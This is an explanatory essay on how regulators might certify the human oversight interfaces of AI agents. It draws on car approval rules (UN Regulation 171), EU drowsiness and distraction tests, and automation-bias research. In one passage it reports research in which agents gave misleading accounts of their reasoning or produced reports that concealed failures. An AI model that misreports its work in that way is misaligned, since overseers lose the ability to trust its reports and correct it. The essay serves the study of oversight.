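# Certifying the human oversight interface of AI agents

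## What does it mean to certify an oversight interface rather than a model?

An AI agent is a system, built on an AI model, that uses software tools to carry out multi-step tasks with limited human direction. Unlike a chatbot that answers questions, an agent can take a goal such as "deal with today's refund requests", work out the steps and carry them out in a company's payment system. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 widely used products, counted a system as an agent only if it could work without continuous user input, break a broad goal into parts, change things through software tools and handle instructions that leave details open.

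Companies often assign a person, the overseer, to supervise an AI agent. The overseer works through an oversight interface, which is everything that lets them see what the agent is doing and correct or stop it. It usually includes a dashboard, an action trace (the record of steps, explanations and screenshots that the interface shows), approval prompts (requests to allow an action before the agent takes it) and a stop control.

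Regulators have two established procedures for checking a product before it reaches the market. In type approval, an authority confirms that a product design meets set requirements. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2018/858* (2018), the authority certifies a type of car, and the manufacturer then certifies that each car it builds matches the approved type. Conformity assessment is the EU's procedure for showing that a product meets legal requirements. The EU AI Act, in the European Commission's edition of *Article 3*, applies the term to "high-risk" AI systems and distinguishes the provider, which develops a system and places it on the market, from the deployer, which uses it in its own work. An outside body can carry out the assessment, but for most categories of high-risk use *Article 43* leaves it to the provider. It is an open question whether either procedure could include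 a test of the oversight interface, separate from any test of the model.

Suppose a company uses an agent to handle refund requests. The agent reads each request, looks up the order, and pays or refuses. It handles 400 requests a day and gets about 2 wrong. One employee oversees it, using a dashboard that lists every decision, approval prompts for large sums, and a stop button. Over an eight-hour shift, a decision appears every 72 seconds and a wrong one about every four hours. The wrong decisions are silent faults, meaning that no warning marks them.

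### Why a model's test results do not settle the matter

A model test gives the model a set of tasks and scores its answers. The refund company might learn from a good test that its agent will get about one request in 200 wrong. But it could not learn whether the employee will find the 2 wrong decisions among the 398 right ones, because no employee took part in the test.

Products built on the same models also have very different interfaces. Staufer and colleagues found that nearly all of the 30 products they surveyed ran on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini models. Ten products showed a detailed action trace, and six showed only a summary of the agent's reasoning. Twenty had a documented way to pause or stop the agent. Four ran autonomously with no documented stop option, though the survey relied on public information and may have missed some controls.

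ChatGPT Agent and HubSpot's Breeze both run on OpenAI's models but differ in the oversight they offer. ChatGPT Agent requires the user's approval for sensitive steps such as a checkout, and it has a mode for watching the work live. Breeze, which businesses use to build their own agents, can run automatically triggered agents in the background without approval, and it is one of the four products with no documented stop option. Even if both products ran on the same model version, that version's test scores would not measure these differences.

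The same interface can also be used with several models, since nine of the products let the customer choose among different companies' models. It can also serve very different people. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) points out that even experts rely too much on AI, especially slightly outside their own field. Its example is an experienced software developer who uses an agent to write code in an unfamiliar programming language. That developer supervises the agent less well than they would in a familiar language, even though the interface is the same.

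Usability specialists have already settled a similar point. The 1998 edition of the standard ISO 9241-11, which Userfocus reproduces in part, defines usability only relative to specified users, goals and contexts. The current edition, from ISO (2018), describes usability as an outcome of use. On this view, a dashboard is not usable in itself, so an inspector could not judge its usability from the screen alone.

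Testing the whole agent instead of the bare model would help, but few companies publish such tests. Only four of the products in the survey had a system card (a developer's published safety report) for the agent itself. OpenAI's evaluation of ChatGPT Agent covers, among other things, jailbreaks, hallucinations, fairness and cyber capabilities, but none of these tests measures whether a user catches the agent's mistakes.

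### The five links of oversight

Suppose the refund agent pays a customer for shoes they never returned. Five things have to go right for the employee to prevent the loss.

1. The interface shows the fault. The dashboard has to display that no return arrived, and not only that the agent paid.
2. The overseer notices it, on one line among 400.
3. The overseer understands it. A missing return record could also mean that the warehouse is slow to scan parcels.
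4. The overseer chooses the right response, which here is to cancel this payment and perhaps look for similar ones. Shutting down the whole agent would hold up every other customer.
5. The response takes effect before the harm does. A stop button that blocks only new refunds is too late for this one.

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) give a very similar list in *Keeping an Eye on AI*. They ask whether overseers have the right information, can detect the relevant cues, interpret them correctly, and have the authority, skill and willingness to act. They also ask whether a workable intervention is available at that moment. They judge oversight by how far it lowers the likelihood and severity of harm, so spotting a fault doesn't count if the overseer cannot stop it.

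Nuclear regulators have put numbers on a chain of this kind. Xing, Chang and DeJesus (2020), in *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment*, describe a method that staff of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission developed to estimate how often people in a plant will fail at a critical action. The method divides the action into detection, understanding, decision-making, execution and coordination between teams, and failure at any one of these counts as failure of the whole. What the interface shows enters as one of 20 factors that raise or lower the chance of error. Time gets its own term:

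P(failure) = 1 − (1 − P_c)(1 − P_t)

P_c is the probability that the person makes a mistake in detecting, understanding, deciding, acting or coordinating. P_t is the probability that the action takes longer than the situation allows. If P_c were 10% and P_t were 20%, the action would fail 28% of the time.

The same reasoning applies to the five links. Even an excellent stop button cannot make up for a dashboard that hides the fault. If each link held nine times in ten, given that the earlier ones had held, the whole chain would hold about 59% of the time (0.9⁵).

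Real failures occur at different links in the chain. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) describes how the agent of Lovable, a service that builds web applications, wrote a login check with its logic reversed, which blocked authorized users and admitted unauthorized ones. Nothing in the building and publishing process caught the mistake, so more than 170 applications went out with it, and one of them exposed 18,697 user records. In other cases the chain broke at its far end, because agents finished consequential actions faster than anyone could reasonably react. The chain can also break in the middle. In the experiment in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an agent that sometimes produced silent faults. Participants often missed the faults while feeling highly confident. Some never produced the evidence that would have exposed the fault, and others misread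 the evidence they had.

### Three things a rule could test

A regulator who wants the refund agent to have a working stop button could require one of three tests. An existence test checks that the button is there. A technical test checks that it works by pressing it and measuring how long payments take to halt. A user test puts people like the real overseers in front of the interface, has the agent make mistakes, and counts how many they catch and correct in time.

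| Part of the interface | Existence test | Technical test | User test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop button | The screen has one | Pressing it halts payments within a set time | Employees press it when they should, and soon enough |
| Dashboard | The company provides one | It lists every decision correctly and without delay | Employees pick out the wrong decisions |
| Approval prompts | The agent has them for large sums | No large refund goes out without an answer | Employees refuse wrong refunds and allow right ones |

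*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes the two ends of this range. At one end is a checklist of items such as the presence of a stop button or a statement that the overseer has had adequate training. At the other is a study in which overseers monitor a system for a set time while researchers record whether they detect problems and override them correctly. Checklists are cheap, but a company can pass one without its oversight being effective. User studies measure effectiveness directly, but they are expensive, need people trained in experimental methods, and their results may not carry over from one workplace to another.

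A technical test can check two of the five links: that the dashboard displays the missing return, and that a cancellation reaches the bank in time if somebody orders it. The other three, noticing, understanding and choosing, happen in the overseer's mind, so only a user test can check them. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) makes this point about pause buttons, which are no use to a person who cannot tell what the agent has done or when to pause it.

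The cheaper tests are still useful. Testers don't need volunteers to find out that a stop button doesn't work. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches, with a user study where the checklist gives no clear result. That seems a sensible way to save money, but a checklist can give a clear result about the wrong thing. For example, it can confirm that a stop button is present without showing whether anyone will press it in time.

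### Automation bias and the trouble with rare faults

One reason a trained employee with a complete dashboard might miss a wrong refund is automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what an automated system says or does. Article 14 of the EU AI Act, on human oversight, mentions it by name. Automation bias is a particular risk with approval prompts. Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which people who keep approving an agent's requests stop paying close attention to what they approve. An employee who has approved fifty correct large refunds is likely to only glance at the next one.

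The other reason is that people are bad at watching for rare events. The classic paper on this is *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), which discusses chemical plants and other industrial processes, with examples from aircraft cockpits. Engineers there automated whatever they could and left the human operator to watch the automatic system and take over if it failed. Bainbridge argued that this gives people the job they do worst, citing vigilance experiments which found that even highly motivated people cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Operators also stop checking a system that has worked acceptably for a long time. An alarm can monitor the system for them, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a written log does not solve the problem either, since people can write down numbers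 without noticing what they are.

If engineers installed the computer because it decides better or faster than a person, the person also has no good way of checking its decisions as they happen. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". The skills needed to take over fade with disuse, so Bainbridge suggested that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a human, may need the greatest investment in training the human.

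The refund dashboard differs somewhat from Bainbridge's control room because something happens on it every 72 seconds, so the employee is not watching a display that hardly changes. But nearly everything that happens is correct, and wrong decisions are as rare as faults in a plant that runs smoothly. Finding out how far the half-hour limit applies to this job would require experiments.

Asking overseers whether they feel in control is a poor substitute for that experiment. *Ironies of artificial intelligence* (Endsley, 2023) cites a meta-analysis of 37 studies that found very little correlation between how well people thought they understood a situation and how well they actually did.

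### Can anyone judge the interface apart from the model?

Bainbridge's argument leads to the main objection to certifying an interface, which is that how well it supports oversight depends on the model behind it. Endsley calls the underlying problem the automation conundrum: the more reliable the automation, the less likely its overseers are to be aware of critical information and able to take over. Passi and Singh likewise argue that highly reliable agents can be harder to oversee than unreliable ones. Suppose the refund company installs a better model and wrong decisions fall from two a day to two a month. The dashboard, the prompts and the employee are the same, but the employee will probably catch a smaller share of the faults. If so, a certificate for the interface alone would not establish how well it supports oversight.

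The objection goes further for AI agents than for chemical plants, because the model writes part of what the interface displays, including explanations and summaries of its own work. A pressure gauge, by contrast, is separate from the controller it helps people check. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents gave misleading accounts of their reasoning or produced reports that concealed failures. A new model can therefore change what the screen shows even if nobody changes the interface's design.

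This is a good argument against certifying a dashboard on its own. A certifier can instead certify the interface for use with a specific model, task and group of users. For the refund company, the certificate would cover the dashboard when customer-service staff with a given training use it to oversee refunds by a particular model version, at 400 requests a day per overseer. The test would still be separate from a model test, because it would measure what people achieve with the interface rather than how often the model is right.

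European Union car law distinguishes a "component", which an authority can approve independently of any vehicle, from a "separate technical unit", which it can approve separately but only for one or more specified types of vehicle. An oversight interface is like a separate technical unit. The AI Act also ties its requirements to a system's intended purpose, which includes the specific context and conditions of use that the provider states, according to the European Commission's text.

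A narrow certificate covers few situations, and a provider that replaces its model every few months may need a new certificate each time. A lower catch rate also doesn't always make the new agent worse, because rare faults that nobody catches can do less total harm than frequent faults that people catch half the time. But the company could no longer cite the old result as evidence that its employee can supervise the new agent.

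## How do car approval rules check that a driver can supervise and take over?

Many new cars can steer, brake and accelerate by themselves on a motorway while the driver remains responsible for what the car does. The driver has to watch the road, notice when the system makes a mistake and take over in time. This job is much like overseeing the refund agent, but faster and more dangerous. In countries that use UN vehicle rules, an authority has to approve the design before a manufacturer can sell such a car. As part of the approval, it examines how the car keeps its driver supervising.

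The rules come from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), under a 1958 treaty whose members recognise one another's approvals, so a manufacturer needs approval from only one of them. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) sets out the procedure. The manufacturer applies to one member country's authority and submits technical documents and a sample vehicle. If the vehicle type meets the requirements, the authority approves it, and every car of that type carries a mark with a circled letter E and the country's number (4 for the Netherlands). The authority can inspect production later, normally once every two years.

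### From Regulation 79 to Regulation 171

The older rule is UN Regulation No 79, which covers steering, including systems that keep a car in its lane. It sets specific requirements for each function, which makes compliance easy to check, but its numerical limits fit only the situations the drafters had in mind. For example, it allowed a driver to supervise remote-controlled parking from outside the car, but only within 6 metres of it. GlobalAutoRegs, a service that tracks vehicle rules, records a proposal to change this limit because it was too short for a driver supervising from behind a vehicle with a trailer.

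Regulation 171 took effect on 22 September 2024. It covers "driver control assistance systems", which help with both steering and speed for long stretches but leave the driver in charge. Its requirements apply to any such system, whatever manoeuvres it can perform. The manufacturer declares what the system does and what its limits are, and the authority uses that declaration to decide what to check. Flix, Lujan Tutusaus and Hidalgo (2026) describe the regulation in *From UN R79 to UN R171* as filling the gap between the assistance functions that UN rules already covered and the automated vehicles still under development.

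A regulator of AI agents would also have to choose between detailed and generic rules. Detailed rules for refund agents would not fit coding agents, and would probably be out of date within a year or two. Generic rules would last longer, but they would leave more to the judgement of whoever applies them.

### "Shall", "shall aim to" and "shall be designed to"

Regulation 171 addresses part of this problem by wording its requirements in three different ways. The wording of each requirement determines how the authority verifies it.

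| Wording | Example | How the authority verifies it |
|---|---|---|
| "shall" | The driver can override the steering with a force of no more than 50 newtons | The system has to comply every time, including in all relevant tests |
| "shall aim to" | On detecting a risk of collision, the system tries to avoid it or make it less severe | The system should generally succeed, but circumstances can excuse a failure |
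| "shall be designed to" | The system keeps the driver engaged with the driving task | The authority assesses the design, because performance tests alone cannot settle the matter |

A system that misses a "shall" requirement does not comply. If it misses a softer requirement, the manufacturer can still explain why and show that the system remains free from "unreasonable risk". UNECE defines unreasonable risk as a higher overall risk than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable situations. A similar baseline would work for the refund company, which could compare its supervised agent with employees who handle refunds themselves.

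The most important requirement for oversight, keeping the driver engaged, is worded "shall be designed to". In its introduction to the regulation, UNECE warns that drivers may supervise a better system less, which Endsley calls the automation conundrum. But the authority checks the engagement requirement largely by assessing the manufacturer's design. The stricter "shall" requirements apply to things the car does, such as when it issues a warning.

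No set of tests can cover every driver on every road, so testing could never fully verify that drivers stay engaged. It could still give useful evidence, and a regulator of agents could require both a design review and a user test.

### From the first warning to an automatic stop

The system is off at the start of each journey. The driver has to turn it on deliberately, and it can assist only if the driver is in the seat with the belt fastened and the driver monitoring is working. The car then checks whether the driver's hands are on the wheel and whether their eyes are on an area that matters for driving, which excludes the dashboard. It judges visual attention mainly from gaze and sometimes from head position.

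Above 10 km/h, the car has to show a hands-on request once the driver's hands have been off the wheel for 5 seconds. The manufacturer can delay this by up to 5 more seconds if the monitoring confirms that the driver hasn't looked away. If the driver does not respond, the car has to add a sound or vibration within another 10 seconds.

The deadlines are tighter for a driver who looks away. The slowest sequence that the original version of the regulation permits is below, with distances for a car travelling at 130 km/h (36.1 metres per second).

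| Time since the driver looked away | What has to happen by then | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|
| 5 s | Eyes-on request | 181 m |
| 8 s | Stronger eyes-on request, with sound or vibration | 289 m |
| 13 s | Direct control alert, telling the driver to take back control immediately | 469 m |
| 18 s | Start of an automatic stop | 650 m |

The last deadline falls 10 seconds after the first escalated warning, so the total is 5 + 3 + 10 = 18 seconds. The car has only begun to respond at that point, and if it then braked steadily at 3 m/s², it would need another 12 seconds and about 217 metres to stop. In the slowest hands-off sequence, a driver who watches the road but ignores every hands-on request could travel for 30 seconds before the automatic stop begins.

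These are upper limits, so a manufacturer can warn earlier, skip stages or give several warnings at once. A car that can propose a lane change and carry it out once the driver confirms must also be able to change lanes during the automatic stop on a motorway, moving towards a slower or emergency lane where possible and safe.

To end an eyes-on request, the driver must look back at the road for at least 200 milliseconds, or longer if the situation requires it. Under the time limits alone, a driver could repeatedly look away for 4.9 seconds and glance back for 0.2 seconds, watching the road only 4% of the time without ever getting a warning. UNECE requires manufacturers to have a strategy against repeated looks away, such as a longer minimum glance or an immediate warning, but the original version of the rules does not specify one.

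The original version is also lenient with drivers who repeatedly disengage. At a minimum, the manufacturer must lock the system until the next engine start after the driver has caused more than one automatic stop. A driver could therefore ignore every warning until the car stops itself, and then switch the assistance back on after that first stop.

The rules on taking over are simpler. The driver can switch the system off at any time. Steering overrides the lane keeping, and the force needed to do so is limited to 50 newtons, roughly the force needed to hold up a 5 kg weight. Braking harder than the system does overrides its speed control, which then stays off until the driver takes a separate action to resume it.

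The regulation also covers a close equivalent of an approval prompt. Some systems propose a manoeuvre, such as a lane change, and wait for the driver to confirm it. They may propose one only for a justifiable reason, and must give the driver enough time to decide. If the driver doesn't answer, or a disengagement warning is active, the car must not start the manoeuvre. After the driver confirms, the car must still check that the target lane is clear and that the reason for the manoeuvre still exists.

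### What evidence does the authority receive?

The authority gets evidence from an audit of the manufacturer's documents, tests on a track and tests on public roads. The manufacturer also has to monitor the system after sale.

In the audit, the manufacturer explains how the system keeps drivers engaged, how it discourages misuse and how drivers can control it when something goes wrong. The manufacturer also has to list any limits of the system that the car cannot detect for itself, and justify why they do not make the system unsafe. Such a limit can produce the car's version of a silent fault, in which the car leaves the conditions it can handle without detecting this, and so can't warn the driver.

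The documents must also include evidence that the driver monitoring and warnings are effective, but UNECE does not specify what kind. A study of ordinary drivers would presumably qualify, but the audit rules do not require one. They do require the authority to check some scenarios itself, including some that test the monitoring and warning system and some where the driver has to control the car at the edge of its abilities. The authority also simulates a failure in at least one component.

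The track tests are far more exact. They include a stationary car ahead, a vehicle cutting in, and a dummy pedestrian crossing at 5 km/h. The authority runs each basic test at least twice and repeats it once if one of the runs fails. To declare a capability, the manufacturer also needs evidence that the system succeeds in at least 90% of the corresponding tests. Extended tests vary conditions such as speed, the type of obstacle and its position.

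But these tests deliberately exclude the driver's influence. Annex 4, which contains the test procedures, requires that driver input not affect the outcome and allows no corrective steering. This makes sense for testing what the car can do, though even a perfect result doesn't show whether a driver would have stepped in if the car had failed.

Annex 4 relies on the audit, and on scenarios that testers create in agreement with the authority, to check driver disengagement, warnings, foreseeable misuse and overriding the system. It requires no test with ordinary drivers, and it sets no number of participants, range of ages or experience, minimum driving time before something goes wrong, or share of drivers who must respond. The only people it mentions on the testing side are "test personnel", so a professional could check the whole warning sequence by deliberately letting go of the wheel or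 looking away. This would show that the sensors and alarms work on time, but not how a commuter would react after forty quiet minutes on the motorway.

The public-road tests do not fill this gap. The authority chooses a route with difficult conditions, such as tight curves and changing speed limits, and observes the system in real traffic. It leaves out safety-critical situations and failures, when the driver's supervision matters most, because testing them on public roads could hurt someone.

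A simulator would allow safe testing. Regulation 171's definitions for virtual testing include "driver-in-the-loop" testing, in which a person in a driving simulator interacts with the system. A manufacturer may use virtual tests in its evidence, but UNECE does not require driver-in-the-loop tests.

Regulation 171 requires a thorough technical test of the oversight interface but no user test. This choice can be defended because the monitoring checks every driver on every journey, whereas a trial with fifty drivers would reveal little about the least attentive driver among millions. However, this defence works only if the monitoring measures attention, and UNECE acknowledges that the monitoring cannot directly detect a driver whose eyes are on the road but whose mind is elsewhere.

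### When the driver may stop watching

UN Regulation No 157, on automated lane keeping systems, instead lets the driver disengage from driving while the system is active, but requires the driver to be available to take over when the system signals. UNECE's introduction to Regulation 171 explains that only an automated system may release the driver from the task, because only such a system can handle, without further input from the driver, every situation reasonably expected in the conditions it was built for.

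Under Regulation 157, an authority therefore mainly has to test the request to take over, including whether it comes early enough and what the car does if nobody responds. The driver normally gets at least 10 seconds to answer the request before the car begins to stop itself, because someone who was reading needs time to understand the road. In Regulation 171, the 10 seconds after an escalated warning are instead a maximum, because the car is travelling without the supervision it needs.

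The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) reports that UNECE's members adopted rules for fully autonomous vehicles on 24 June 2026, to take effect in January 2027. Manufacturers will need rigorous testing, audited safety management, continuous monitoring and data recording.

For AI agents, the same distinction would require a provider to declare whether its agent needs constant supervision or can work alone until it asks for help. The refund agent fits neither category well. The company would like its employee to do other work until a prompt appears, but silent faults produce no prompt. An agent that cannot reliably detect when it needs help does not meet UNECE's condition for letting a driver disengage.

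### Hands-off driving and the 2026 amendments

UNECE has already extended Regulation 171 twice, each time allowing the car to do more. Its members publish major changes like these as numbered "series" of amendments.

| | Original version | 01 series | 02 series |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving with hands off the wheel | Hands-on request after 5 s, or 10 s if the driver watches the road | Allowed on motorways at up to 130 km/h while the driver watches the road | Allowed on motorways, including during manoeuvres that the car starts |
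| Manoeuvres the car starts without confirmation | No provisions yet | On motorways, with hands on the wheel | On motorways with hands off, and on other roads with hands on |
| Legal status in early December 2026 | In force since September 2024 | In force since September 2025 | Adopted in June 2026, not yet binding |

The 01 series also made the monitoring stricter, as UNECE's *Reglamento n.o 171 de las Naciones Unidas* (2025), the official Spanish text, sets out. In hands-off driving at 130 km/h, the eyes-on request must come after 3.5 seconds instead of 5. If the later deadlines stay the same, the slowest path to an automatic stop falls from 18 to 16.5 seconds, in which the car travels about 596 metres. A driver who looks back after an eyes-on request, then looks away again for at least a second within the next two seconds, gets another request immediately.

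The lock-out is also stricter. The car must disable the system for at least 30 minutes after one automatic stop, after two direct control alerts, or after three escalated warnings within half an hour. A manoeuvre that the driver confirms can start only once the monitoring has detected that the driver looked where that manoeuvre requires. Before the car starts a manoeuvre on its own initiative, the driver must have time to refuse. If the driver refuses, the car cannot try the same manoeuvre again unless circumstances change or a collision is imminent.

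An amendment of this kind becomes binding after a waiting period. A United Nations notice (2025) records that no country applying the regulation objected to the 01 series in the six months after its notification, so it became binding on 26 September 2025. The members' administrative committee adopted the 02 series in June 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026). On the same timetable, the 02 series would become binding around January 2027. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary, a late change to the text also sets 1 September 2029 as a date for no longer accepting certain type approvals, presumably those granted under earlier versions.

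The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road-safety group, opposes the 02 series. In *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules opens door* (2026), it argues, much as Bainbridge does, that more capable systems turn drivers into passive supervisors. Its automation specialist, Frank Mütze, objects that the driver remains fully responsible in law while the car does more of the driving. He calls it "a recipe for disaster" to have people monitor a complex machine for long periods and then step in within a split second. ETSC also says that watching the road does not prove a driver is ready to act. It wants an EU agency to investigate crashes involving these systems.

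GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026) reproduces the record of the January 2026 meeting of UNECE's working party on automated vehicles, where some governments also expressed doubts. China's representative asked whether there was evidence that the earlier versions were safe enough, and whether anyone had evaluated them before extending the rules again. Norway's representative raised a similar question and welcomed the stronger driver monitoring, but worried that hands-off driving and manoeuvres started by the car would bring assistance too close to automated driving.

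The chair of the task force that drafted the amendments replied that the work had always proceeded in phases, that each phase added new uses, and that none was meant to repair safety defects in an earlier version. The working party's chair added that members still expected the regulation to improve safety, and invited all delegations to send data.

There is a reasonable case for the change. Common rules fill a regulatory gap, and the 02 series allows more but also requires stronger monitoring and warnings. Regulation 171 also describes assistance as a way to reduce drivers' workload. CLEPA, the European association of car suppliers, welcomed the original regulation, saying it would enhance both safety and automation. But when China asked whether there was evidence that the earlier versions were safe enough, the task force chair explained how the rules grew and did not answer the question.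 A mandatory user test would have produced evidence about their safety.

The argument continued in May 2026 over a proposal to also allow hands-off driving on "highway-like" roads under the 01 series. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADAS task force status report to GRVA* (2026) records that China found the category incompatible with its road classification, France said it was meant only for the 02 series, and Norway asked how it would improve safety. The working party amended the proposals for the older versions and sent them to a vote in November 2026.

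### What carries over to AI agents

The graded warnings would be fairly easy to adapt for AI agents. If the refund company's employee stops checking decisions, the dashboard could show a reminder, then sound an alert, then stop the agent from making new payments. After several such episodes, the company could lock the agent until a manager has looked into the problem. A certifier could test the whole sequence in an afternoon.

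The time limits need converting for agents, because the risk depends on how much an agent does while nobody is watching. The refund agent makes a decision every 72 seconds. If it paused ten minutes after the employee left, it would have made about eight unsupervised decisions, with roughly a 4% chance that one was wrong. An agent that deleted ten files a second would delete 6,000 in the same time. A rule for agents could therefore limit the number or total value of unsupervised actions as well as the time.

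The rules for confirmed manoeuvres would improve many approval prompts. Silence would count as a refusal, and before acting, the agent would check again that the reason for the action still held. An approval would count only if the overseer had opened the relevant record, much as the 01 series requires the driver to look in the right place first. An agent that received a refusal could not ask again a minute later. These rules would make careless approval harder, though they would not prove that the overseer had understood the request.

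However, these measures all respond to an inattentive overseer, not to a faulty agent. An employee who studies every line of the dashboard but misses a wrong refund would get no warning.

The driver's view of the road has no close equivalent for the refund employee. UNECE does not count looking at the dashboard as watching the road, and the driver can see a lorry through the windscreen whether or not the car's software has detected it. The employee has only a dashboard, and the agent may have written part of what it shows. To give the employee a view that doesn't depend on the agent, the company would have to display records that the agent cannot alter, such as the warehouse's own list of returned parcels.

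Cars and agents differ most in their safe state. Stopping usually lowers the risk from a car, but a car stopped in its lane can still cause a crash, so UNECE wants some cars to move towards a slower or emergency lane first. The refund agent has a tolerable equivalent, since it can hold new requests while customers wait, but many agents don't. An agent that stops halfway through moving a company's customer records may leave some in the old database, some in the new one, and a few in both. An agent that stops after selling a client's shares but before buying the replacements leaves the client exposed to market movements.

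Car makers face a smaller version of this problem when a driver stops paying attention during a lane change. For manoeuvres that the car starts itself, the 01 series requires the manufacturer to describe whether the car will finish the manoeuvre, stop, or do something else if this happens. GlobalAutoRegs lists a similar requirement in the 2026 proposal to amend the original version. A certifier could ask an agent's provider to describe, for every type of action, whether the agent would finish it, reverse it or leave it half done. If none of those is acceptable, the overseer has to check the action before it starts.

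## What do driver-monitoring tests measure, and do they keep drivers attentive?

Regulation 171 largely lets manufacturers decide how to prove that their driver monitoring works. The European Union has more precise test procedures for two warning systems, one for drowsy drivers and one for distracted drivers, which new cars must have even if they cannot steer themselves. Both procedures put people in the driver's seat, so they could in principle supply the user test that Regulation 171 lacks.

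### Ten drowsy drivers

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1341* (2021) sets out the drowsiness procedure for vehicles that can go faster than 70 km/h. The system it covers estimates drowsiness mainly from how the person drives. A tired driver makes fewer small steering corrections and more large, fast ones, and the car wanders more within its lane.

The manufacturer has to test the system in a study with people and give the authority the results. The Commission held that a machine imitating a tired driver, though cheap and repeatable, would not work, because the system infers a physical state indirectly from driving patterns, and no programmable machine or defined set of tests can fully reproduce those patterns.

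The study needs at least 10 participants who resemble the vehicle's intended drivers and had no part in developing the system. They drive in a simulator, or on a real road with a safety backup such as a second driver with a spare set of pedals. About every five minutes, they rate their own sleepiness on the Karolinska Sleepiness Scale, which runs from 1 ("extremely alert") to 9 ("fighting sleep"). The system must warn the driver by level 8 ("sleepy, some effort to keep awake") and may warn at level 7.

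A warning counts as a true positive if the driver's rating just before or just after it is 7 or higher. If a driver's rating reaches 8 without a warning, the classification usually depends on the next rating. Another 8 or 9 makes the episode a false negative. A 7 makes it an outlier, which the manufacturer has to document but does not count as a false negative. If the rating drops below 7, the manufacturer discards the data, because the driver's ratings are probably unreliable.

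The manufacturer then works out a sensitivity for each participant, which is the share of that person's drowsy episodes in which the system gave a warning:

sensitivity = true positives / (true positives + false negatives)

If a driver became drowsy in three tests and the system warned them in two, its sensitivity for that driver would be 67%. The manufacturer averages these sensitivities across participants, so a driver with one drowsy episode counts as much as a driver with five.

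Point 8 of the test procedure offers two ways to pass. The average sensitivity can be above 40%, or the lower bound of a 90% confidence interval can be above 20%. The Commission explains the second option as meaning that 95% of participants have a sensitivity of more than 20%. If the sensitivities follow a normal distribution, as the Commission assumes, that amounts to:

mean − 1.645 × standard deviation > 20%

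The thresholds fall to 35% and 17.5% for tests on an open road. They rise to 45% and 22.5% for simulator tests with more than 15 minutes between ratings.

The two options differ greatly in how many drivers a system must warn. The smallest study the rules permit has ten drivers who each have one drowsy episode, so each driver's sensitivity is either 0% or 100%. A system could pass on the average by warning five of them in a simulator or four on an open road, but it would have to warn nine to pass by the second option. The Commission prefers the second option because it shows that the system works for nearly everyone, but manufacturers can use either. The Commission set the requirements at a level it considered realistic, given how much drowsiness varies between people and how immature the technology was.

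Neither option limits false alarms. The Commission tells manufacturers to minimise errors, but a system that beeped every five minutes throughout the journey would have a sensitivity of 100% and would meet the pass mark, just as an excellent system would. An inspector would presumably object to it, and its owners would soon turn the warnings off if the manufacturer let them, as the rules permit.

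One recommendation is to mute the warning during the study so that it does not wake the driver before the next rating. This makes sense for testing whether the system detects drowsiness, but a study with muted warnings cannot show whether a warning makes drivers more alert or persuades them to stop for a rest.

The authority itself does little. Its technical service (testing body) reviews the manufacturer's data and runs a test, proposed by the manufacturer, in which the system is supposed to give a warning. If it gives no warning, the technical service can repeat the test up to twice.

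### Fourteen places to look

The authority has more to do under the distraction rule, Regulation (EU) 2023/2590. According to the European Commission's *Safer cars, safer roads* (2026), all new cars and vans in the EU have needed a distraction warning system since 7 July 2026. The Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/...* (2023) divide the view from the driver's seat into three areas.

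| Area | What it covers | Does a long look require a warning? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The roof, and anything inside the car more than 55° to the left or right | No |
| 2 | The windscreen and windows, with a margin of 10° around them | No |
| 3 | Anything more than 30° below eye level that is not in the other two areas | Yes |

At 50 km/h or more, the car has to warn a driver who has looked at Area 3 for 3.5 seconds. Between 20 and 50 km/h, the limit is 6 seconds. Manufacturers can add up to 1.5 seconds in difficult conditions that they have declared in advance. Without that extra time, a car travelling at 49 km/h covers about 82 metres before the warning is due, compared with about 49 metres at 50 km/h.

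Frank Mütze of the road-safety group ETSC argues in *New Driver Monitoring Requirements for Assisted Driving* (2024) that the longer limit makes no sense, because cars travel at these lower speeds on streets with cyclists and children. Mütze also calls systems that meet only the minimum "virtually useless", because they need not detect long looks at dashboard height, where drivers use touchscreens and often mount their phones. The test does include the touchscreen, but where possible it uses points within Area 3, so a manufacturer can keep the screen outside the area that requires a warning by mounting it high enough.

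The authority or its technical service tests the system with at least one driver, by default someone without glasses, a hat, a mask or a beard. The driver knows how the system works and looks attentive for at least 15 seconds before each measurement, then looks at a set point until a warning comes or is 3 seconds overdue. There are up to 14 such points, including each knee, the lap, the passenger's footwell, the gear shifter and the touchscreen. The tester tries each one at 20–35 km/h and again at 50–65 km/h, which makes up to 28 measurements. With a half-second tolerance included, the system counts as having missed the look if it hasn't warned the driver within 4 seconds at the higher speeds or 6.5 seconds at the lower ones.

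After a miss, the tester can repeat the measurement up to twice, with the driver acting out a different distraction each time. The European Commission included these re-tests to filter out mistakes by the test driver. The system fails a measurement only if it also misses both re-tests, but one failed measurement is enough to fail the whole system.

This pass rule is good at finding blind spots but much weaker at finding systems that are merely unreliable. If the camera can't see the driver's eyes when they look at their lap, the system will miss that point three times in a row and fail. But a system that randomly misses one look in five has a 0.2³, or 0.8%, chance of missing three in a row, so its chance of passing all 28 measurements is 0.992²⁸, or about 80%.

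Manufacturers must also submit results from repeated tests with human drivers and show that the system works for a representative part of the EU's driving population. The Commission doesn't set a minimum number of drivers or a minimum detection rate.

### The UN versions and Euro NCAP

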